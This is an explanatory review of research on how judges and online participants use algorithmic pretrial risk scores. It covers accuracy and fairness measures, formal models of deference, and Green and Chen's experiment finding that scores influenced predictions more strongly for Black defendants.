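# Do people decide more accurately and fairly with algorithmic risk scores? The evidence, and Ben Green's findings on unequal deference

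## Risk scores, the people who use them, and how accuracy and fairness are measured

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, such as missing a court date or defaulting on a loan. The statistical model or points table that produces the score is called a risk assessment tool. Courts, child-protection agencies and lenders give these scores to officials, who make the decision. The results therefore depend on both how good the score is and how the official uses it. Researchers have studied bail most closely, and most of the vocabulary comes from bail.

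### A bail decision in Kentucky

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on two drug-possession charges, two traffic violations and a gun charge. Megan Thornton, a district judge, had to decide whether White could wait for trial at home. Thornton set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent the next 83 days in jail, as McKay (2025) recounts in *Who decides?*

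Kentucky judges usually make this decision over the telephone, without the defendant on the line. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant, works out the score and presents the case to the judge, who decides within a few minutes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright reports on eight sample calls that Kentucky had put online. In these calls, the judge heard the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident drawn from the police report. Nobody stated the defendant's race, though a name and a county can suggest it.

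By 2018 the risk information came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that Kentucky adopted in 2013 and that Arizona, New Jersey and Utah also use statewide. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine factors, which cover age, the current charge and the person's record. The tool uses these to estimate the chance that a person on release will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. It reports the first two estimates as scores from 1 to 6 and the third as a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

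The Public Safety Assessment does not recommend release or detention, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Recommendations come from a separate grid, which APPR's *The Release Conditions Matrix* describes as matching each combination of scores to a presumptive level of release. Local officials write the grid, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different counties. Judges can depart from the recommendation, and in Kentucky they have needed to give the pretrial officer only a few words, such as "flight risk", to do so.

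### How a points table works

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a tool that the state's pretrial agency had built by fitting a regression to its own past cases and turning the result into points.

| Question about the defendant | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and a year in the area? | 0 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 |
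| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case? | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier missed date on a criminal traffic charge? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor convictions? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior convictions for violent crime? | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 |
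| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 |

A total of 0–5 points meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), earlier misdemeanor convictions (2), a missed court date in one of them (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13, which is moderate. If the same defendant could not show a means of support, the total would be 14, which is high. Judges heard only the level, so a score could rise from 6 to 13 without changing what they heard, but one more point changed it from moderate to high. "Moderate" came without a probability and meant only that a defendant was riskier than those rated low and less risky than those rated high.

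In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation to this tool that everyone at low or moderate risk be released without money bail. It set the cutoff at 14 points, whereas Albright calculates that a cutoff matching judges' existing decisions would have been 4. The legislators wanted more people released, and that preference could not have been derived from a regression.

### Measuring accuracy

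Most of the experiments on risk scores ask people for a probability and then compare it with what happened. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, the first of a series of experiments by two Harvard researchers, graded each prediction with the Brier reward:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. A 30% prediction earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant commits no violation and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the defendant commits one. Because the error is squared, people earn the most on average by reporting the risk they believe is correct. Someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect 0.79 by reporting 30%, 0.75 by reporting 50%, and 0.70 by reporting 0%.

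The scale is narrower than it looks, because a person who knows nothing and answers 50% every time already scores 0.75. The largest differences in this literature are about two or three hundredths, and judging whether that is a big difference takes some care.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the bad outcome whom the tool, or the person judging them, rated high-risk. If 70 of 100 defendants would have stayed out of trouble and 7 of those 70 are rated above the cut-off, the rate is 10%. The rate depends on the cut-off, which Green and Chen set at a predicted risk of 50%.

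Risk scores are calibrated when they match how often violations occur, so that about 30% of people with a 30% score go on to commit one. When researchers compare racial groups, they ask whether people with the same score commit violations at the same rate in each group.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen violator above a randomly chosen non-violator. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Green and Chen built a tool with an AUC of 0.67, which they considered comparable to the PSA and to COMPAS, another tool that US courts use. A tool with that AUC puts roughly a third of such pairs in the wrong order. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the tool's calibration without changing its AUC.

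### Three comparisons

"Does the score help?" is ambiguous, since the answer depends on what one compares. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) distinguishes three ways of deciding: the person alone, the person with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. That leaves three tests for the person who has a score:

1. Do they do better than a person without one?
2. Do they do better than the score would by itself?
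3. Do they do better than whichever of the two is better alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls success on the first test "human augmentation" and success on the third "human-AI synergy", which is also called complementarity. If the score is more accurate than the person, the second and third tests are equivalent. If the person is more accurate, the pair could beat the score and still be less accurate than the person alone.

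A tool can pass the first test and fail the others. In Green and Chen's experiment, online participants predicted the risk of real defendants, some with a risk score and some without. Participants without the score averaged a Brier reward of 0.756, those with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone averaged 0.807. False positive rates were 17.7% without the score, 14.8% with it, and 10.1% for the score alone. Showing people the score closed about three-fifths of the gap in reward between unaided participants and the score alone.

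In the data from which Green and Chen drew their cases, 29.8% of released defendants committed a violation. If the cases in the experiment had the same rate, a participant who predicted 30% for every defendant without reading any files would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than participants who were shown the risk score.

The same pattern appears well beyond bail decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, finds that on average a person with AI does better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

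A tool's own accuracy does not determine the result of any of these tests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, separates three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens once a judge has it. Albright makes a similar criticism of studies in which algorithms outperform people. These studies compare a court with no algorithm to a court where the algorithm decides, but usually a judge sees the score and then decides at their own discretion. Green and Chen call this usual arrangement "algorithm-in-the-loop".

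### Three meanings of fairness

One standard of fairness is equal error rates, which means that among people who would have caused no trouble, the same share of each racial group is rated high-risk or detained. Another is equal treatment at the same score, which means that two people with identical scores get the same decision whatever their race. Court studies often use a simpler measure, which is whether the gap in outcomes between groups shrank after courts began using the score.

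These measures of fairness conflict mathematically. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 20% and 60%, and both are exactly right in each of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people score 60%, compared with 20 in group B. A judge detains only the people who score 60%, so people with the same score get the same treatment. In group A, 60 people would have caused no trouble, and the judge detains 20 of them, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, the judge detains 8 out of 72, or 11%. The detention rates also differ, at 50% and 20%, even though the scores are calibrated and the judge applies the same rule to everyone.

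In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues show that removing such a difference while preventing as much crime as possible requires a different cut-off for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. They also describe the case that made the problem famous, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants there who did not reoffend, COMPAS was more than twice as likely to label Black defendants risky as white ones. Whether that makes COMPAS unfair depends on the standard of fairness used, and a study that reports "no unfairness" has usually checked only one of the three.

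### Too much deference and too little

Deference is how far a person's judgment moves to, or stays with, the algorithm's output. People can defer too much or too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to notice that the system has missed something, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system despite evidence against it.

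Algorithm aversion is the reverse, a reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people. It arises partly because people forgive another person's mistake more readily than the same mistake by an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports, from a review of earlier work, that the aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, so results from online volunteers may not generalize to judges.

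Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same group of people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. Automation bias was 9.0% and algorithm aversion 45.1% in its sample of the general public, compared with 3.9% and 44.4% in a sample from the US Military Academy. "Aversion" may be too strong a word for some of this behavior, since a person who reasoned their way to a different answer is counted the same way as one who distrusts machines. The study does show that an agreement rate is hard to interpret, because judging whether an official should have followed the score requires knowing how the case would have turned out.

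### The outcomes nobody observes

It is often impossible to know whether a decision was correct. White spent 83 days in jail, so no one can know whether he would have come to court had Thornton released him. Researchers can observe misconduct before trial only among people who were released, just as they can observe default only among people who got the loan. This is the problem of selective outcomes, which economists call "selective labels".

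Because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, developers train tools on released defendants, whom judges had already considered safer. For the same reason, researchers can't check whether a judge's detentions were correct. McKay points out that judges can see when a lenient decision goes wrong but never when a harsh one does, which gives a cautious official a reason to be harsh. Green and Chen avoided the problem by using only defendants who had been released. This let them score every prediction in their experiment, but it left out the people judges had thought too risky.

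Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated what share of all defendants, including those who were detained, would have missed court or been rearrested if released. They used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which were assigned to 268 judges almost at random within a given court and period. Each judge therefore saw similar defendants, so if one judge had released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would have been close to the rate for all defendants. No judge did, but some released many more people than others. The economists plotted misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate, separately by race, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Their estimates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

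### Unequal treatment without race as an input

Arnold and his co-authors used those estimates to test a machine-learning tool that had no access to race, ethnicity or gender. They set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Some of that gap reflects the difference in misconduct rates. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76.0% of the original. For a simpler regression model, closer to the points tables that courts use, the same comparison gave a gap of 6.7 points.

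The racial gap in the tool's recommendations was mostly among defendants who would have gone on to misconduct. Calculated from the published estimates, the tool's release recommendations covered about 65% of the white defendants in this group and about 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have gone on to misconduct, the difference was too small to distinguish statistically from zero, so an auditor who compared only false positive rates might well have approved the tool.

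Risk scores can differ by race even when race is not an input. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) traces this disparity to the other inputs. In New York, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, as one would expect if past policing and prosecution had been harsher on them. A tool that adds points for convictions therefore tends to give them higher scores. In a conventional model, the disparity was 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, at equal misconduct potential. Adjusting each input removed it, and also correcting for selective outcomes cut the squared error of the predictions by 12.1%. However, the adjustment has to use race explicitly, and the economists consider its legality unclear.

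The method also cannot correct for possible racial bias in arrests. Misconduct here includes rearrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, holding "misconduct potential" equal does not hold conduct equal, and the true disparity would be larger than 7.9 points.

### Why a fair tool does not guarantee fair decisions

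Even if a county adopts the corrected tool and it works perfectly, the judge still makes the decision, and still hears a name, a list of charges and a police account of the incident. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, states that unless the official strictly follows the algorithm, any fairness in its output may not carry over to the decisions.

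This failure can occur even when the judge isn't bigoted. Kentucky's 2011 table already adds 2 points for prior misdemeanor convictions. If a judge is told that a defendant's risk is "moderate" and then raises that estimate because of the convictions, the judge has counted them twice. If one group has longer records on average, this double counting affects its members more often, even if the judge never thinks about race. A judge might also readily accept a high score for one defendant but look for reasons to doubt it for another.

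A score that fails some test of fairness may still make officials' decisions fairer, if their decisions without it were worse. The CCC report cites a case in hiring, where algorithmic screening of résumés reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates. An audit of the tool alone would miss such effects, because finding them requires comparing what officials decide with the score and without it.

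## What simulations and formal models predict

### An algorithm in the judge's place

Much of the hope for risk scores rests on their consistency. A statistical model always gives the same output for the same inputs, while a judge may also react to a defendant's demeanor. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a policy digest from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, notes that such reactions make it hard to know how consistent judges are across courtrooms, or even across defendants.

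Reformers also hoped risk scores would reduce crime. If judges often misjudge who is risky, a court could reduce crime without jailing more people by detaining some high-risk people it now releases and releasing an equal number of low-risk people it now detains. Reformers hoped, too, that scores might replace assumptions based on race. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite evidence that people who lack objective information about someone fall back on assumptions about that person's group.

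The best-known estimate of the gains comes from a 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which simulated New York City's bail decisions as if an algorithm had made them. They trained a model on past cases to rank defendants by predicted risk, and the simulated court detained the highest-risk defendants first. With the same number of people in jail, crime fell by up to 24%. The court could instead hold crime at its actual level and detain up to 42% fewer people. Either way, racial disparities in detention could shrink. The model predicted missed court dates, which the Bureau of Justice Assistance describes as the only legal ground for the decision in the city's non-felony cases, so the 24% fall in "crime" is mainly a fall in people failing to appear.

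Any such simulation lacks some of the outcomes it needs, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. The algorithm chose which of them to detain until its release rate matched a stricter judge's, and the researchers compared the remaining misconduct with that under the stricter judge. This procedure only removes people from the released group, so every outcome it needs is on record.

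Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges make as many mistakes as this kind of comparison implies. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but still release them, because the judge thinks jail is wrong for someone so young. The simulation would count that release as a prediction error. Later work suggests that some of the errors are real. The economist Ashesh Rambachan analyzed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

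Risk scores don't guarantee a smaller racial gap either. For the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), researchers built their own tool and applied it to the records of 175,000 New York City defendants. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Algorithms Used Appropriately Can Reduce Racial Disparities* reports that deciding by risk alone would have detained fewer people than judges did but widened the racial gap, with 22% of Black defendants, 16% of Latino defendants and 10% of white defendants detained. The researchers then tried the same scores under a different rule, which considered jail only for people charged with violence or domestic violence and detained only those at moderate or high risk. This rule would have cut detention by 51% compared with existing practice and detained 13% of Black defendants and 13% of white defendants.

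Albright's criticism applies to these simulations because Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm replaces the judge instead of advising one. Their 24% figure therefore does not predict what would happen in a court that shows judges a score. A judge who ignored the score would gain nothing from it, but one who used information the algorithm lacked to depart from it in the right cases could do better than the simulation. Economists have built formal models of how judges might respond to a score.

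### A biased judge and an accurate prediction

Developers often leave race and gender out of a tool to prevent unequal treatment. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) examines the effect of this omission when the person making the final decision can see which group someone belongs to.

In one model, the algorithm summarizes past cases. The decision-maker sees the person's characteristics, including group membership, and starts with beliefs about each group that may be wrong. The decision-maker then combines the algorithm's prediction with those beliefs and acts on the result.

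Suppose a judge deals with two groups of equal size. The true risk is 25% in group A and 35% in group B, but the judge believes the risks are 15% and 45%. The judge gives equal weight to the algorithm and these prior beliefs, so a prediction for either group moves the judge's estimate for that group halfway to the predicted risk.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
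| Judge with no prediction | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| Algorithm that uses group | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Judge advised by that algorithm | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Algorithm that leaves group out | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Judge advised by that algorithm | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

Leaving out group membership would remove the gap if the algorithm made the decisions, but when the judge decides, it widens the gap from 20 points to 30. The judge knows that the 30% prediction is an average over both groups, and the judge's own estimates of 15% and 45% also average 30%, so the judge has no reason to revise either one. If the pooled prediction were 36%, the judge would conclude that defendants in general are riskier than expected and raise both estimates by the same amount, leaving the gap at 30 points.

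The general rule is short. Let *m* stand for the judge's initial estimate for each group, *r* for the algorithm's prediction for that group, and *w* for the algorithm's influence, which is the share of the distance between the two that the judge closes. With group-specific predictions,

$$\text{final gap} = (1-w)(m_B - m_A) + w(r_B - r_A)$$

If the prediction is pooled and the judge is equally unsure about the two groups, the final gap is $m_B - m_A$, no matter how much the judge trusts the algorithm.

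The result depends heavily on whether the judge realizes that the prediction leaves out group. A judge who took 30% as an estimate for each individual defendant would move halfway toward it for both groups, to 22.5% and 37.5%. The gap would then be 15 points, which is smaller than with group-specific predictions. The direction of the judge's error matters too. A judge who wrongly thought both groups had a 30% risk would learn from group-specific predictions that they differ, and a gap of 5 points would open. Some judges may also have accurate beliefs but detain members of group B at a lower level of risk, which a better prediction cannot fix. Gillis and colleagues therefore claim only that leaving group out may fail to reduce disparities and may sometimes increase them.

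They also tested the idea in an experiment. In a plan registered in November 2022, they said they would recruit 1,250 US adults online. Each participant would look at up to 12 people who had taken a six-question math test and predict how well each had done, with more pay for more accurate predictions. The profiles gave the test-taker's gender, age and whether they had a four-year college degree. Participants also saw an average score from earlier test-takers, which stood in for the algorithm. Some saw an average for men and women together, and others saw one for the test-taker's own gender.

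The plan had three versions of this comparison, with averages covering all earlier test-takers, only those in the same age range, or only those who matched on both age range and education. The age-only version was the main one, with 750 of the 1,250 places. Gillis and colleagues expected gender-specific averages to raise predictions for women relative to those for men.

The average gender gap in predictions was smaller when the averages were gender-specific. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Gillis (2025) concluded that leaving protected characteristics out of a decision aid can have unintended consequences for fairness. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence about bail, where the stereotypes concern race and crime and the official has usually seen thousands of cases.

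### A recommendation that is costly to reject

Judges can also misuse advice even when they have no mistaken beliefs about any group. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who understands the risks correctly but has something to lose by overruling the algorithm.

Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble has a cost, $c_I$, and releasing someone who goes on to misconduct has a cost, $c_{II}$. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost low releases a defendant whenever the probability of misconduct is no higher than

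$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

If a bad release is three times as costly as a needless detention, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and the defendant commits a crime, the judge faces an additional personal cost, Δ, such as an audit or public criticism. The cut-off becomes

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

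With Δ equal to 1, the threshold for release is 20%. Suppose the judge puts a defendant's risk at 22% after considering everything, including the algorithm's advice. The judge would release this defendant without the extra cost but not with it. The extra cost therefore changes the decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk.

The extra penalty can also be psychological. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people make risky choices, people measure outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that their model follows from this theory if the recommendation sets the reference point. For a judge who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, a recommendation to detain lowers the cut-off for detention from 25% to about 14%, and a recommendation to release raises it to 40%. The judge follows the recommendation when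 the risk falls between those two figures.

This makes the judge's own knowledge less useful, because a judge who has good reason to think a defendant is safe may still follow a recommendation to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this reluctance to overrule the algorithm can never improve decisions when the judge and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each mistake is. It can even make a recommendation worse than no recommendation. If the judge and designer disagree, the reluctance may help by bringing the judge's decisions closer to what the designer wanted.

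Deferring to recommendations to detain may do little harm. In the paper's main example, the judge sees one number and the algorithm uses another, both drawn independently between 0 and 1, and misconduct occurs when the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above one half. If a bad release counts as a loss of 3 and a needless detention as a loss of 1, the formulas imply an average loss per case of 0.375 for the judge alone, 0.188 for the judge with the recommendation, and 0.219 for a judge who never overrules a recommendation to detain. Even complete deference to those recommendations therefore gives up only a sixth of the benefit. But in this example the algorithm's information is as good as the judge's. If its recommendations were random, the same judge would detain people for no good reason.

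McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend detention less often when judges are reluctant to overrule it, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, so that judges rely on their own information in borderline cases. They prove that if withholding a recommendation puts no pressure on the judge, some policy of this kind makes the judge and algorithm together perform at least as well as the better of the two alone. The same approach can work for a bare risk score, since a judge may read a high score as a recommendation to detain. Hiding some scores can help a judge who is afraid to go against them, though it would only hurt one who used them purely as information.

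### Telling the explanations apart

If a score helps only by giving judges better information, misconduct should fall for a given number of people detained. In that case, adding a recommendation to a score that judges already see should change very little, because it provides no new information about the defendant. If a recommendation acts as a default that is hard for judges to depart from, adding one should change decisions even when the score stays the same, especially for defendants near the cut-off. Kentucky's 2011 law attached recommendations to existing risk levels, which let Albright test this. Green and Chen tested whether seeing a score makes people give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

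A score can also protect judges from blame. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to if the release goes wrong. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. In the numerical example above, if a low score reduced the weight the judge gives to a bad release from 3 to 2, the judge would release defendants with a risk of up to 33% instead of 25%. Researchers might not be able to distinguish this effect from that of better information using court records alone, because both lead to more releases of low-scoring defendants.

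A judge who gives risk scores more weight for one group than another would respond differently to the same score. Suppose a judge thinks two defendants each have a 30% risk and then learns that the algorithm rates both at 50%. If the judge moves 30% of the way toward the score for a white defendant and 60% of the way for a Black defendant, the new estimates are 36% and 42%. The judge now rates the Black defendant as riskier, even though the judge and the algorithm had each rated the two defendants equally.

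Fear of blame could produce a similar pattern in court records. A judge who expected harsher criticism if releasing a Black defendant turned out badly might follow high scores more often for Black defendants, without believing they were any riskier. Experiments that ask online volunteers for a probability can help separate fear of blame from beliefs about risk, because they measure beliefs directly and the volunteers' careers are not at stake. But without that career risk, the experiments cannot show how much fear of blame affects judges.

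## Green and Chen's first experiment: different responses to the same score

Green and Chen ran their first experiment over one week in June 2018. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for short online tasks, and asked them to predict how real defendants had behaved after a court released them. Green and Chen expected people who saw a risk score to predict less accurately than the score, and to misjudge their own accuracy and the score's. They also expected participants to be especially likely to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

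### Twenty-five defendants each

The defendants came from a US Department of Justice dataset of 151,461 felony cases from 1990 to 2009, covering 40 of the country's 75 most populous counties. Green and Chen kept the cases of Black and white adults who were released before trial, which left 47,141. They counted any defendant who missed court or was arrested again as having violated the terms of release.

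They trained their tool on 80% of these cases. It used the defendant's age, type of offense, prior arrests, prior convictions and record of missing court, but not race or gender. Its AUC was 0.67, and its scores ran from 10% to 60% in steps of 10 points. At each score, Black and white defendants committed violations at statistically indistinguishable rates, so a participant who treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently was not correcting a known error in the tool.

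Green and Chen drew 500 defendants, 303 Black and 197 white, from the remaining cases. The Black defendants averaged 4.2 prior arrests, compared with 2.4 for the white defendants, and 33.0% of them had missed court before, compared with 19.3%. The gap in outcomes was smaller, with 31.4% of the Black defendants and 27.4% of the white defendants committing a violation.

Each participant read short descriptions of 25 defendants, picked at random from the 500, and estimated each one's risk in steps of 10 points. The descriptions gave the five facts the tool used, plus race and gender. Of the 554 participants, 304 also saw the tool's score and 250 did not. Nobody judged the same defendant both with and without the score, so Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for each defendant.

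Participants earned $2 for taking part and up to 8 cents more per prediction, in proportion to the Brier reward. Green and Chen dropped 47 of the 601 people who finished because they failed an attention check or needed more than three tries at a comprehension test. The remaining 554 participants made 13,850 predictions. Four-fifths of these participants were white, and about two-thirds had a college degree.

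### More accurate with the score, but less accurate than the score

Seeing the score raised participants' average Brier reward from 0.756 to 0.786, but the score alone would have earned 0.807. False positive rates also fell when people saw the score, but stayed above the score's own rate. Of the 304 people who saw the score, 72 earned more than the score would have on their 25 cases, 37 earned the same and 195 earned less. The 500 defendants had the same violation rate as the full dataset, 29.8%, so answering 30% every time would have earned slightly more than the average participant who saw the score.

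In an exit survey, 156 participants explained how they had used the score. The ten who copied it earned the most, averaging 0.81, and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. Another 79 started from the score and adjusted it, while 58 formed their own view and then took the score into account. Both of these groups averaged 0.79. Green and Chen found no strategy that beat the score.

The score earned a higher average reward than participants did without it, but in most cases the participant's prediction was at least as accurate. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reused the 6,250 predictions that participants had made without the score and found that the score was more accurate in only 33.31% of them. The score's average is still higher because the Brier reward penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose five defendants each have a score of 20%, a participant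 rates them all at 0%, and one of them commits a violation. The participant is closer in four of the five cases but has an average reward of 0.80, while the score's average is 0.84.

The more confident participants were in their predictions, the worse they performed (p = 0.0186). Those who saw the score also rated the tool's accuracy, but their ratings were not significantly related to how well it performed on their own 25 cases, even though its average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants. Their ratings of its fairness were also unrelated to the difference between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. But they could tell roughly how much the score had influenced them.

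Green and Chen take this as evidence against a common defense of risk scores, which is that judges will know when to overrule the scores. But it was a hard test, because participants never learned how the cases had turned out and so could not have known how well the tool had done on their 25 defendants. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 online participants to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be arrested again. The correlation between participants' estimated and actual accuracy was 0.49 while they were learning the outcome after every prediction, and −0.05 once that feedback stopped. Judges fall between these two conditions, because they get feedback only on the people they release.

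### Influence when the score was higher or lower

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen used three numbers for each defendant: the average prediction without the score (*c*), the average prediction with it (*t*), and the score itself (*r*). Influence is then

$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

If participants without the score average 50%, the score is 30%, and participants with it average 38%, influence is (38 − 50)/(30 − 50), or 0.6. Dividing by a small gap makes the result unstable, so Green and Chen left out the 112 defendants whose score was within 5 points of the average without it. Influence averaged 0.61 for the remaining defendants, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment.

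When the score was lower than the average unaided prediction, its influence hardly differed by race (0.61 and 0.60, p = 0.77). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). The participants' careers were not at stake, so the fear of blame that might affect a judge cannot explain this difference.

Suppose participants would rate a defendant's risk at 30% without help, and the score is 40%. With these levels of influence, the average prediction rises to 36.8% if the defendant is Black and 35.4% if the defendant is white. Since participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points, these averages could result from 68 out of 100 people switching from 30% to 40% for the Black defendant and 54 out of 100 for the white defendant. Green and Chen report a "25.9% stronger" influence for Black defendants, which is the relative difference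 between 0.68 and 0.54. The difference in average predicted risk in this example is 1.4 percentage points.

Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Green and Chen used a regression to predict influence for defendants whose score was above the unaided average. Influence was higher for people with more prior convictions and people arrested for a violent crime, but it was also higher for Black defendants when those factors were held constant.

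### How firm is the influence gap?

Green and Chen had predicted the direction of the gap, which makes a fluke less likely. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

They also grouped defendants by how far the score was from the unaided average. The racial difference was statistically significant only where the score was about 10 points higher, with influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.52 for white ones. Most cases with scores above the unaided average were probably in that range, since those scores were only 11 points above it on average. But the finding is limited to small disagreements. The experiment had no cases in which the score was, say, 40 points above what people would have guessed, and people might react quite differently to a gap that large.

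The evidence is weaker if the increase is not divided by the gap. Scores above the unaided average raised predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.076). When Green and Chen counted every prediction separately, the increases were 7.7 and 6.4 points, and the p-value fell to 0.003. Their statement that the score caused a "20.3% larger" increase for Black defendants comes from this second version. The first comparison, by defendant, is more cautious because about 15 people with the score judged each defendant from the same description. An alarming detail in that description could have affected all 15 predictions, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

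Each unaided average also came from only 12 or 13 people, so chance could distort the measured influence. Suppose the unaided average is 30%, when a larger group would have averaged 35%. If the score is 40% and the true influence is 0.5, participants who see the score average 37.5%. Measured influence is then (37.5 − 30)/(40 − 30), or 0.75, which is too high. This error would inflate influence more for Black defendants if unaided participants tended to rate them higher relative to their scores, because when a score appeared to be above the unaided average, chance would more often be the reason. The data on deviations suggest that participants did rate them higher. The error could therefore account for some of the gap, but the published averages are not enough to estimate precisely how much.

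Later experiments have only partly reproduced the finding. Noti and Chen found an influence gap in one of their conditions but no deviation gap. Fogliato and colleagues found no racial difference in influence.

### Deviations from the score

Green and Chen's other measure, deviation, compares the participant's final prediction with the score instead of the unaided estimate. It equals the final prediction minus the score, so it is positive when the participant predicts a higher risk than the tool.

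| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Prediction equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Prediction below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Average deviation | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |

The difference in average deviation was statistically significant (p = 7 × 10⁻¹³). However, race did not predict deviation once Green and Chen controlled for the defendant's other characteristics. Participants went above the score more for defendants who were younger, had a violent charge, had more arrests and convictions, or had missed court before. Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average, so this pattern affected them more.

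The tool had already used all of those facts to compute the score, so Green and Chen conclude that participants were in effect counting them twice. A Kentucky judge would do the same by raising a "moderate" rating because of convictions already included in the points table.

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of bias, which becomes clear when one writes it in terms of influence. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, their second paper of 2019, Green and Chen express a prediction as a weighted average of the unaided estimate and the score:

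$$t = (1 - I)\,c + I\,r$$

Subtracting *r* from both sides gives

$$\text{deviation} = t - r = (1 - I)(c - r)$$

Deviation therefore depends on both how much the score influences people and how far their unaided estimate was from the score. Two groups can have different deviations even when influence is identical. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant both have a score of 30%, but people who haven't seen the score would estimate 40% for the Black defendant and 25% for the white defendant. With an influence of 0.6 for both, the final predictions are 34% and 28%. The deviations are +4 and −2 points, a gap of 6 points that looks like biased use of the score. But showing the score reduced the gap between the two predictions from 15 points to 6, removing more than half of the disparity.

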